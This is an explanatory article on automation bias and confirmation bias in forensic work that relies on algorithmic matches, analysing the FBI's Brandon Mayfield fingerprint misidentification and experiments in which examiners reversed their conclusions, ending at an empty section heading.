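# Automation bias and confirmation bias in investigations that rely on algorithmic matches

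## How algorithmic searches work and how bias enters

Police forces and crime laboratories use software to search large collections of fingerprints, faces and DNA profiles for items that resemble a piece of evidence. The software usually returns possible matches rather than an identification. A trained examiner then compares them with the evidence and reaches a conclusion that investigators and courts may rely on. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output instead of one's own examination. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, perceive or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. Both can affect the same comparison, because a list of candidates gives the examiner an expectation before the comparison starts.

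Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits from the early 1990s, and experiments on bias among fingerprint examiners followed in the mid-2000s. For some years, researchers in the two fields rarely drew on each other's work. As late as 2011, Dror and Wertheim wrote in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* that research on forensic bias had looked only at people and ignored the influence of the search software they used.

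### One fingerprint search from start to finish

A latent print is a fingerprint left at a scene, usually partial or unclear, whose source is unknown. An exemplar is a print taken from a known person, for example during an arrest. If investigators have a suspect, an examiner can compare the two prints directly. Otherwise, the examiner uses an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which searches a database and returns the most similar prints. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General described how the FBI ran these searches around 2004 in its review of the mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. The FBI began to revise its procedures after that case, but many laboratories follow the same main steps.

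The examiner first encodes the latent print by marking, on a screen, selected places where a ridge ends or splits in two and the direction of the ridge at each. FBI examiners' judgment shaped the results before the software compared any prints. They did not mark every point they could see. They avoided the sharply curving core of a print and clusters of points on either side of a gap, because the software gave heavy weight to the number of ridges between points and could miss the true source if that count was unclear. They also had to narrow the search, since the system could cover no more than 30 percent of the main criminal file at once. An examiner might enter the likely finger, the general pattern of the print, or the sex or race of the person sought.

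The software then compared the marked points with stored prints, in databases that covered more than 47 million people, and gave each print a similarity score. It returned a candidate list of the 10 or 20 highest scorers. A similarity score measures how closely two items resemble each other, not the probability that they share a source. The FBI's scoring formula left out much that an examiner uses, including the path of a ridge between two marked points and fine details such as pores. If the person who left the print is not in the database, the top candidate is somebody else, whose print may be a close non-match, meaning an item from a different source that closely resembles the one searched.

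FBI data on searches that led to an identification, a small fraction of all searches, show that the identified person had received the top score more than 80 percent of the time and one of the top three scores more than 90 percent of the time. These figures seemed to support the ranking, but they leave out searches that produced no identification, and the examiners who made the identifications were working from the ranked list. The figures therefore don't measure how often the top candidate is the true source or whether the ranking influenced the examiners.

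Examiners judge the candidates using ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). In analysis, the examiner studies the latent print alone and decides whether it has enough clear detail to compare. The order matters because seeing a feature first in a clear exemplar can lead the examiner to see it in a murky latent print where it does not exist. But several examiners told the Inspector General that they went back and adjusted their reading of the latent print after looking at the exemplar. The FBI did not require a written record of the analysis. The marks made for the computer search preserved some of what the examiner had seen beforehand, but only the points he or she chose to encode.

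During comparison, the examiner compares the two prints ridge by ridge. During evaluation, the examiner reaches one of three conclusions: identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) or inconclusive. The FBI set no minimum number of agreeing features for an identification, but a supervisor had to approve any based on fewer than 12 points. One true discrepancy ruled out a candidate, but a difference caused by smearing, pressure or the surface counted as distortion and did not. The FBI's procedures contained no criteria for accepting distortion as the explanation for a difference. An examiner who already expects a match can therefore attribute a doubtful difference to distortion without breaking any rule.

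The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification by reaching the same conclusion. The second examiner knew that a colleague had declared a match, though not which features the colleague had relied on, and the two sometimes consulted each other. If the verifier disagreed, the supervisor could choose another, and no policy required anyone to document the disagreement in the case file. FBI witnesses described refusals to verify as extremely unusual, but the procedure offered no way to tell whether this was because first conclusions were nearly always right or because verifiers were reluctant to contradict them.

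A face recognition search follows the same steps. An operator submits an image of an unknown face (the probe image), such as a frame from a shop's camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for stored photographs and returns a candidate list ranked by similarity score. A human reviewer then decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe image.

### Four biases in one comparison

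Suppose an examiner is working on a smudged latent print from a burglary. One man ranks first on the candidate list, with a score far above the rest, and a detective has mentioned that he has two burglary convictions. Four biases could affect what happens next.

Contextual bias occurs when case information that is irrelevant to a judgment influences it. The man's convictions may matter to the detective, but they are irrelevant to whether the ridges match, so the examiner shows contextual bias if knowing about them makes a doubtful ridge look more like a match. Automation bias occurs if the examiner gives the man's first place on the list too much weight and skims the other candidates. Anchoring occurs when later estimates stay too close to a starting value. After seeing the high score, the examiner might start with an impression of "very similar" and then adjust it too little for each difference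 found. Confirmation bias occurs when the examiner, now expecting a match, searches for points that agree and attributes those that disagree to distortion.

The terms overlap because contextual and automation bias name the source of an influence, while anchoring and confirmation bias describe how it affects judgment. A single misreading of a ridge could be an instance of all four. The distinction is still useful in practice, because withholding the convictions would remove the contextual influence but not the influence of the ranking.

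### Wrong advice and missed warnings

Research on automated aids distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues that simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 percent did so, compared with 25 percent of pilots using a traditional checklist.

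*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

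Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while those without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Skitka and colleagues reported that people without an aid outperformed people with one, but that advantage came from the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An aid can improve overall performance and still introduce mistakes that people would rarely make alone.

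A further experiment in Skitka's report tested remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member, a "Verify" prompt on the screen, or an instruction that participants must check the aid's directives made no difference to either kind of error. Training that explained the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omissions. The students were novices with several things to watch at once, whereas a fingerprint examiner can study one print for as long as it takes, which limits how far the results apply to examiners. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in medical tasks that people performed without any competing task.

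In a fingerprint search, a commission error would be to identify the wrong person because the software ranked that person first. An omission error would be to pass over the true source because the software ranked it low. If the true source is missing from the list altogether, the search has failed, but this does not show that the examiner's judgment was biased. Automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, requires contrary evidence that the operator could reasonably have recognised, and an examiner who has only the list cannot recognise a print that is not on it.

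### Mental shortcut or excessive trust

People do make these errors, but it is less clear why. Jovchevski and colleagues sort the earlier studies into two accounts. In the first, people take a mental shortcut, accepting the machine's cue to save the effort of looking for more information, whatever they think of the machine. In the second, people trust the machine more than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey took the second view in 2010, attributing both automation bias and the related lapse of complacent monitoring to overtrust. They also found that bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis. A candidate list falls somewhere between these two kinds of aid, because it singles out one person to look at first but leaves the decision open.

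The 2026 paper uses the two accounts to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. An operator with the weak form never checks the contrary evidence, while one with the strong form sees it and follows the machine anyway. The main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. The change made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29.

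One objection is that an expert who is unsure of a judgment may be rational to defer to a good system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated if reliance exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, regardless of the expert's confidence. This is persuasive when the operator knows of a specific weakness, as with their imagined loan officer who follows a credit score despite knowing that the system's data underrepresent applicants like the one being assessed. It is less persuasive for the 38 pathology cases, because deferring to a system that is usually better will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the wrong answer does not by itself show that the deference was biased.

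Evidence is mixed on whether people trust advice more because it is labelled as coming from a machine. In a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, among participants who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent of the control group chose to cooperate, compared with 44 percent of those encouraged to do so by advice said to come from an AI. The same advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 members of the public to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. On average, participants agreed with AI guidance on 48.4 faces and with human guidance on 46.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among participants given AI guidance, though, those with more positive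 attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones.

The two accounts probably describe different cases, and earlier work by Skitka and colleagues suggests how the cases differ. Belief that computers are superior strongly predicted compliance when contrary information was in plain view, but attention and effort mattered more when it was hard to obtain. Contrary evidence in a smudged fingerprint is hard to obtain, so an examiner without much faith in the software could still be susceptible to the bias. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" on similar grounds, because it suggests a single fault in the user and favours remedies such as training, which do not address every cause.

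The way people and machines divide the work also affects how much room a person has to disagree. Dror and Mnookin (2010), in *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains*, distinguished three forms of cooperation, which Dror and Wertheim summarise:

- Technology may simply save effort, as a calculator does for someone who could do the sum by hand.
- Expert and machine may work as partners, each doing what the other cannot, as when a doctor interprets an X-ray.
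- The machine may make the main judgment while the expert works in its shadow, as with a breath test for alcohol.

On paper, AFIS belongs with the partnerships, since no person could search millions of prints and the software does not declare identifications. If an examiner routinely approved the top candidate, AFIS would belong in the last group, even with the same software and written procedure.

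### Bias, error and the decision threshold

A biased judgment can be correct, and an unbiased one can be wrong. A simple model shows how. Busey and Dror, in *Special Abilities and Vulnerabilities in Forensic Expertise*, describe examiners as weighing the similarity they perceive in two prints against what they have found in past examinations before they decide. Let *e* stand for the strength of the evidence in the prints, *b* for the push that bias adds and *t* for the threshold at which the examiner declares a match. The examiner declares a match when

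*e* + *b* > *t*

If the threshold for a match is 7 and bias adds 1.5 to the evidence, evidence of 6 rises to 7.5 and becomes a match. Evidence of 3 still falls short at 4.5, and evidence of 8 is a match with or without the bias. At these values, bias changes the outcome only when the evidence is above 5.5 and no higher than 7. In 2009, Dror used more elaborate models of decision-making to make the same point, that bias may shift the weight of the evidence without moving it across the threshold. Bias can also prevent a match. A bias of −1.5 would lower evidence of 8 to 6.5, causing a missed match.

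Whether the outcome is an error depends on who left the print, which is outside the model. If the evidence of 6 comes from the true source, the bias has led the examiner to a correct identification they would otherwise not have made, but if it comes from a close non-match, the identification is false. Errors can also occur without bias. A search through millions of prints makes it more likely that a stranger's print will reach, say, 7.2, and an examiner who fairly applies the old threshold of 7 will then identify the wrong person. Dror and Mnookin raised this concern about AFIS and argued that examiners using it need a higher standard of similarity than they did before large databases.

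The model simplifies by treating evidence and bias as separate quantities, but an examiner who sees a ridge ending because the exemplar has one will count it as evidence. Researchers cannot measure *e* and *b* separately from a finished comparison, so they have to infer bias by giving examiners the same prints with different information and comparing their conclusions.

A threshold also forces a graded judgment into a category. The FBI's examiners expressed identifications with complete certainty, and the professional standards they followed ruled out "probable" or "likely" ones. A likelihood ratio keeps the gradation. It states how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another:

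LR = P(evidence | the suspect left the print) ÷ P(evidence | someone else left it)

If the observed agreement would occur with probability 0.8 when the suspect left the print and 0.001 when an unrelated person did, the likelihood ratio is 800. The odds that the suspect left the print are this ratio multiplied by the odds based on the other evidence. If those earlier odds were 1 to 10,000, the comparison raises them to 800 to 10,000, a probability of about 7 percent. A confession or a criminal record belongs in the earlier odds. If the examiner lets it influence the likelihood ratio as well, a court that combines the ratio with those odds will count the same information twice.

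## The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint misidentification

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, because its fingerprint examiners had concluded that he left a print on a bag of detonators in Madrid. The print came from an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reconstructed the error from about 70 interviews, thousands of pages of documents and the advice of three outside fingerprint examiners. Reviewers had prints from the true source, which are unavailable after many mistaken identifications, so they could compare the latent print with both men's known prints and see which of the features the FBI had relied on were really there.

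### From the Madrid bag to the arrest

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a blue plastic bag with detonators and remnants of explosives inside. Only two of the prints on the bag were clear enough to use. Spain sent images of these and other prints through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print unit with long experience of computer searches, encoded the suitable ones. On March 15 he searched three databases, which held prints from criminal arrests, military and government service, and suspected terrorists.

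According to the office's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Green began to think the next day that he had a match for print 17. The software had ranked this candidate, who came from the criminal file, fourth of 20. Green asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two prints on the screen, and Wieners thought the comparison looked good. Green completed his examination and identified the candidate as the source. He then stopped comparing the other candidates, as was the unit's usual practice. He said that until then he had known only the candidate's FBI number and which finger the print came from. He next opened the candidate's record, which gave Mayfield's name, his Army service and a dismissed charge of burgling a car as a teenager.

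John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the unit on contract, verified the identification on March 19. Wieners discussed it with Green and Massey and agreed without fully examining the prints himself. The upper left of the latent print had details that did not appear in Mayfield's exemplars, and Wieners said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go". He accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other did not think the upper left was a separate touch and may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

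FBI agents put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance that afternoon. They soon learned that he was a Muslim with an Egyptian-born wife, and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. With the approval of a special intelligence court, they secretly searched his home and office. On April 19 a supervisor at headquarters wrote that agents had found "no corroborating evidence linking Mayfield to the bombing". There was no record of foreign travel, and his passport had expired. The supervisor leaned towards the theory that Mayfield had touched the bag in the United States and someone else had taken it to Europe.

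Spanish police were surprised from the start that an American's print had turned up among those of local suspects, and on April 13 their laboratory reported a negative result. FBI examiners looked again and by April 15 had declared themselves "absolutely confident" in the match, without first finding out why Spain disagreed. On April 21 Wieners went to Madrid to explain the identification. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities but objected to the upper left of the print and the shape of the ridges at the bottom. Wieners and an FBI colleague left expecting Spain to agree eventually, but two Spanish officials later said their side had agreed only to examine the prints again.

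In early May, journalists began to ask about an American suspect. The FBI feared that Mayfield would flee, so it arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, a status that allows the authorities to detain someone whose testimony they need without charging them with a crime. The court appointed Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner chosen by Mayfield's lawyers, to check the print. On May 19, Moses testified that it was Mayfield's. The same day, Spain told the FBI that it came from Daoud's right middle finger. Police had found documents with Daoud's name where suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up, and they already had his prints on file from an immigration violation. The court released Mayfield to home detention on May 20, after 14 days in custody, and dismissed the proceeding on May 24.

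Daoud's finger accounted for the upper left of the print, and Wieners said his "heart sank" when he saw it. But the FBI laboratory did not immediately accept Spain's identification. Some examiners still favoured Mayfield, others favoured Daoud, and others thought the latent print was a mixture of both men's. Wieners had come to believe it was Daoud's but did not say so, because he no longer trusted his own objectivity. After a night's work on May 23, the laboratory declared the print of "no value" for identification, which left Mayfield under suspicion and undermined the Spanish case. Stephen Meagher, a unit chief who had played no part in the original identification, identified the print as Daoud's in mid-June.

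### Reading the latent print from the exemplar

In fingerprint work, circular reasoning means using features of the exemplar to decide what is in the latent print, then counting those features as agreement between the two. When the Inspector General's office assessed the causes of the misidentification, it found evidence of this in a chart of 15 matching points that Green prepared for the Spanish police on March 22.

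Other FBI examiners later used ten of those points to identify Daoud. These features lay in similar positions on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them, so Green was right that the latent print had a feature at each of these places. The other five points had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. All five were blurred or ambiguous in the latent print, and two were at its outer edge, where the image of a ridge can stop even though the ridge itself continues. None of the five was among the seven points Green had encoded for the search.

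Those seven points are the best record of what Green saw before Mayfield's exemplar could influence him. After seeing it, he changed five of them, and each change brought his reading of the latent print closer to Mayfield's print. The table compares both readings with Daoud's fingerprint, using the numbers on Green's chart where the review gives them.

| Point | Green's encoding before the comparison | Green's reading after seeing Mayfield's print | Daoud's finger |
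|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
| 5 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge ends |
| 12 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
| 13 | Ridge ends | Ridge splits | Ridge ends |
| One further point | Ridge ends | Same feature, one ridge lower | Agrees with the first reading |

Green's first reading had been correct in four of the five cases, and his revisions made those four wrong. At point 5, the same biased process happened to correct a mistake. Green also wrongly encoded points 2 and 3 as ridge endings in his first reading and never changed them. On Daoud's finger, the ridges split at both places.

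Green told the reviewers that when he compared prints, he ignored his encoding and considered the latent print from a new perspective. No FBI rule prohibited this. But by then he had the exemplar beside the latent print, and because he had set his encoding aside, he never had to explain why his first reading was wrong.

The examiners also relied on much finer details, such as pores, the shapes of ridge edges and tiny dots between ridges. Green said he did not look for usable details of this kind in the latent print until he had started comparing it with Mayfield's. None of the details he and Wieners cited corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners had considered one pair of dots "very persuasive", but it appeared only in a rolled print from Mayfield's Army service. The dots were missing from a flat impression of the same finger made that day and from the prints taken when police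 arrested Mayfield as a teenager. The examiners counted the fine details that agreed and apparently attributed the many that did not to normal variation between impressions.

The examiners also excused larger differences. To explain the upper left of the print, they had to believe that Mayfield had touched the bag a second time with part of a fingertip that no exemplar recorded, or that another person's touch happened to line up with his. Yet the ridges flowed consistently across the gap, and there was no visible change in pressure. Two points that were 1.52 mm apart in the latent print were only 1.09 mm apart in Mayfield's. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting as it touched the bag, but some distances were longer in the latent print while others, in the same general direction, were shorter. The reviewers accepted that each explanation might be plausible by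 itself, but objected that the identification depended on so many.

Moses reasoned much as the FBI examiners had. While studying the latent print, he could not tell whether the upper left came from the same finger as the rest. He then failed to find two prominent points from that area in Mayfield's exemplar, and concluded that the area might belong to another finger or another person. He left the area out because of this difference, which should have counted against the identification.

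The five changed points are strong evidence that Green's reading of the latent print moved towards Mayfield's print. The evidence about the five missing features is somewhat weaker, because examiners do not encode everything they see, so Green might have noticed some of them earlier. The consultants who found little support for these features in the latent print also knew by then that Daoud was the source, which could have affected their reading. The Inspector General thought Green would probably have avoided the error if he had recorded the clear features of the latent print before the comparison. That is plausible, although the ten genuine resemblances would still have been there.

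### A search that worked as designed

Two people's fingerprints very rarely share ten corresponding points. The review found no systematic study of how often this happens, but the published examples it cites had only eight or nine, and some of those used prints cropped to hide the differences. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight. The FBI's ten points were not all exact matches, however. Green had correctly identified the type of only three, as ridge endings or splits, and the other seven matched in position but not reliably in type.

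Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so the search could return only other people's. The Inspector General described Mayfield's inclusion among the candidates as the system "performing exactly as intended". From the prints of millions of people, the search selected those most likely to confuse an examiner looking at an unclear latent print, whereas a malfunctioning search might have produced candidates who were easy to reject.

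According to the review, this danger is far smaller when the suspect comes from ordinary detective work. If police suspect an innocent man because a witness named him or because they traced his car, they did not select him for his fingerprints, so there is no particular reason to expect his prints to resemble the latent print.

Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner with the US Postal Inspection Service, had served for 14 years on a professional board that investigated complaints of mistaken identifications by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 such errors and said that all but one involved candidates from computer searches. The Inspector General agreed with him that these candidates need special care.

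Smith's recollection does not provide an error rate, which would require the number of identifications that examiners made from computer searches over those years and the number they made by other means. Suppose that 24 of 25 errors came from searches. Searches would be no riskier than other methods if they also produced 24 of every 25 identifications, but 24 times as risky if they produced only half. Smith also knew only of errors that somebody had discovered and reported, and cases in which the computer supplied the suspect may be easier to remember.

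### Two explanations of the error

Soon after the FBI withdrew the identification, its laboratory convened an International Panel of seven fingerprint experts. They met for two days in June 2004, before the laboratory had issued its report identifying Daoud. They interviewed three FBI examiners and studied images of the prints, but could not take the images away to write their individual reports. The laboratory's summary of those reports gave three main causes:

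- Green had not completed his analysis of the latent print before he ran the search.
- The power of the computer match and the pressure of a high-profile case had led him to expect a match.
- Knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners.

The Inspector General's office had more time and witnesses than the panel, as well as detailed charts of the Daoud identification. Like the panel, it rejected the FBI's first public explanation, that the digital image was of poor quality. It named the unusual similarity of the prints and circular reasoning as major causes, along with reliance on fine details, weak explanations for differences, the poor quality of the similarities and failure to reconsider after Spain's negative report. It did not find enough evidence that case pressure or the verification procedure had contributed, though it thought either could cause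 errors in future.

The office rejected the idea that the examiners had placed too much faith in the matching technology. Mayfield was only fourth on Green's list of candidates. Green had already declined to identify anyone from the other two databases, and he had searched at least seven other prints from Spain without declaring a match. He and his colleagues knew that most searches end without a match. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of automation bias, in which an examiner accepts whichever candidate the software ranks first, but it does not rule out a weaker influence. Once Green had noticed a resemblance, knowing that the software had picked this print from millions might have made the resemblance seem more meaningful. Nothing in the record shows whether it did, and the case is much better evidence of confirmation bias than of automation bias.

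The argument against case pressure as a cause is less convincing. The Inspector General pointed out that Green was under just as much pressure to identify the other Spanish prints, and did not. But those searches may never have offered him such a close non-match, and pressure would matter most when a decision was close. The review did identify one way pressure could have an effect. FBI examiners who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect usually declared the latent print to be of "no value", so investigators never heard about the unresolved suspect. An examiner afraid of letting a terrorist go might prefer to declare a match. The Inspector General proposed reporting such comparisons as inconclusive instead.

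Massey declined an interview and had left no record of his reasoning, so there was little direct evidence about verification. Other witnesses described him as careful and independent. He had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not rely on Green for work or promotion. But Wieners, who was not acting as a formal verifier, admitted that his regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review.

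The Inspector General gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, reached the same conclusion. This is reasonable evidence against workplace pressure as the cause of the error, but it does not rule out the influence of expectation. Moses knew what the FBI had concluded, and later described when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Massey and Wieners also knew Green's answer before they gave their own. The agreement of all four examiners was therefore weaker support than four independent examinations would have been, and the case cannot show whether a verifier who did not know the answer would have caught the mistake.

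The review still raised concerns about the verification procedure. Wieners had not had to resolve a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, though his unit had made thousands of identifications. By the time of the report, the FBI had announced plans for blind verification that would include deliberate non-matches.

### Mayfield's religion and the conduct of the investigation

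Mayfield sued the government in October 2004, claiming among other things that the FBI had singled him out because he was a Muslim. The Inspector General found that the laboratory's examiners did not know his religion when they identified him. The records available to them listed his name, his arrest and his military service, and the FBI learned of his faith only after its field investigation had begun.

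By the time Spain reported its negative result, however, the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion and his terrorist client. Wieners acknowledged that the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American washing-machine advertisements. The Inspector General attributed the failure to reconsider mainly to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own examiners, but thought that Mayfield's religion and other facts from the field investigation had probably contributed. Contextual bias may therefore help to explain why the error persisted, although it does not explain the original identification.

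The Inspector General concluded that the field agents investigated and arrested Mayfield mainly because of the fingerprint, not his religion, and would have used the same methods whatever his faith. Some government witnesses, however, acknowledged that his religion was a factor. The review found no intentional misconduct by FBI employees but criticised the sworn statements the FBI gave the court to obtain its warrants.

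One of these statements said that, after the April meeting in Madrid, "it was believed that the SNP [Spanish National Police] felt satisfied" with the FBI's identification. An earlier draft had described Spain's negative report in more detail. The FBI's representative in Madrid objected because Spanish sources had supplied the report in confidence, and the final version did not specifically mention the report. When Mayfield's lawyers challenged the identification on May 17, the judge replied that the Spanish authorities had agreed with the identification.

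According to the same sworn statement, agents had found no record of foreign travel by Mayfield, so he might have travelled under a false name, and the "likelihood of false travel documents" suggested that he might flee. The Inspector General called this inference unfounded. An FBI supervisor said that it rested on the search of Mayfield's home, but the wording was already in a draft written before the search. Apart from that search, the only evidence that witnesses could offer for false documents was the fingerprint identification.

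## Experiments in which fingerprint examiners reversed their own conclusions

We cannot tell from the Mayfield case how much the examiners' expectation of a match contributed to the error, because nobody could repeat the examination without that expectation. Experimenters can come closer to measuring such an effect by giving an examiner the same two prints twice, with different information each time. If the examiner's conclusion changes, the cause cannot be a difference in the prints or in skill between two people. The new information may be the cause, but an examiner's judgments also vary from one occasion to the next, so an experiment has to separate the effect of the information from that variation.

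### An old match presented as the Mayfield error

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Charlton, who supervised a police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that examiners would not change their conclusions, according to the Pacific Standard article *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

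The five examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following 12 months, without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that he or she had identified as a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

About five years after the original decision, a colleague gave each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. None of the five knew what Mayfield's print looked like. They had their usual equipment and unlimited time, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner again called the pair a match, three declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to reach a conclusion.

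The experiment had no control condition, in which examiners would have looked at an old pair again without the false story. Dror and colleagues defended their small sample by arguing that if it had been ten times as large and none of the additional examiners had changed their minds, about 10 percent would still have proved vulnerable (four in 50 is 8 percent). But this assumes the story caused all four changes, an assumption that a control condition would have tested.

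The story was also unusually strong because it effectively gave the examiners the answer. If it had been true, it would have been excellent evidence that the prints came from different people, but that evidence would not have come from the ridges.

### Confessions and alibis

In a second experiment, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton used more ordinary case information and added a control condition. Charlton's doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (2011), lists every decision. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases, for a total of 48 trials. Each expert had originally identified four of the pairs and excluded the other four. Two outside experts confirmed those conclusions and rated half the pairs as relatively difficult.

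Four of each examiner's pairs came back with only a request to evaluate the prints. The other four came with information that pointed to the wrong answer. The information might be that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime, if the examiner had once identified the pair, or that the suspect had confessed, if the examiner had once excluded it.

| Earlier conclusion | Information supplied | Changes on difficult pairs | Changes on easier pairs |
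|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Identification | Suggested exclusion | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Exclusion | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Exclusion | Suggested identification | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The often-quoted figure of 17 percent comes from the 24 trials with biasing information, in which examiners changed four conclusions. In the 24 control trials, they changed two, or 8.3 percent. If the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 trials, four or more would have landed in the trials with biasing information about one time in three. Charlton nevertheless attributes the whole 16.6 percent to the biasing context.

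One examiner made three of the six changes, two with biasing information and one without. Excluding that examiner leaves two changes in 20 trials with the information and one in 20 without it. Retellings of the experiment can also omit the control condition. Three of the six experts changed conclusions after receiving new case information, and a fourth changed only a control decision, but Pacific Standard reported that all four had done so after receiving it.

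In the trials with biasing information, examiners changed four of their 12 earlier identifications, three to exclusions and one to "cannot decide". In the control condition, they changed one of 12. Examiners given information suggesting guilt changed none of their 12 earlier exclusions, and the only exclusion to become an identification did so in the control condition. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that a confession leads examiners to identify the wrong person, which is the error that matters most to an innocent suspect. But 12 trials are too few to rule it out. If a confession changed one exclusion in ten, there would be a 28 percent chance of seeing no change in 12 trials.

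Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude someone than to identify them. This is plausible, because an examiner who has heard that the suspect was in custody can exclude them by treating just one doubtful difference between the prints as real.

### How often examiners change their minds anyway

A much larger project measured how consistent examiners are when they see only the prints, on a screen, with no case information. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) reports the first test, in which 169 examiners each assessed about 100 pairs of prints. About seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of them on 25 of the same pairs, without telling them that the pairs were repeats, and reported the results in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012).

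The examiners repeated 236 of 265 correct identifications, or 89.1 percent. Of the rest, 20 became "no conclusion" and nine became exclusions. They also repeated 426 of 470 correct exclusions, and the other 44 all became "no conclusion". Roughly one conclusion in ten changed without any prompting, but complete reversals were much rarer, occurring in 3.4 percent of the identifications and none of the exclusions.

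Some inconsistency is useful, because examiners were less likely to repeat mistakes than correct answers. They repeated only 68 of 226 mistaken exclusions and none of the four false identifications that the researchers retested. The time between tests seems to explain little of the inconsistency. When examiners judged whether a latent print was good enough to identify someone, they agreed with their earlier answer 92.2 percent of the time after a few days and 89.7 percent after seven months.

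Dror and Charlton's control rate of 8.3 percent is close to this baseline. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners changed 8 percent of identifications they had rated easy or medium, and 31 percent of those they had rated difficult. At those rates, a set of six difficult and six easier identifications would produce between two and three changes. Dror and Charlton saw four changes with biasing information and one without, which is compatible with either a moderate effect of context or none.

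Ordinary inconsistency is much less likely to explain the result of the experiment with the Mayfield story. If each of the five examiners had an 11 percent chance of changing an identification, at least four would do so about once in 1,500 repetitions. At the 31 percent rate for difficult pairs, it would happen about once in 30. Three of the four changes were also complete reversals, which Ulery and colleagues rarely saw. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups examined different prints under different conditions, but the result is good evidence that a strong false story can overturn an expert's conclusion.

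Five examiners are too few to show how often this would happen. Four of the five changed their conclusions, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28 percent to more than 99 percent, and that range applies only to the story they were told and to similar examiners and prints. The second experiment would be more relevant to everyday casework, but it is too small to show how much a confession or an alibi adds to examiners' existing inconsistency.

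Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, statistically combined results to estimate experts' consistency and bias. They put consistency at 89 percent, almost the same as the figure Ulery's group later reported for identifications. But their data came from six examiners who unknowingly judged their own archived cases again, some with added case information. Dror and Charlton's experiment fits this description, so the analysis probably reuses the same small set of decisions and should not count as separate support. Dror and Rosenthal also argued that their findings apply at least as strongly to less established forensic fields, although they had tested only fingerprint experts.

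### Why difficult comparisons change most

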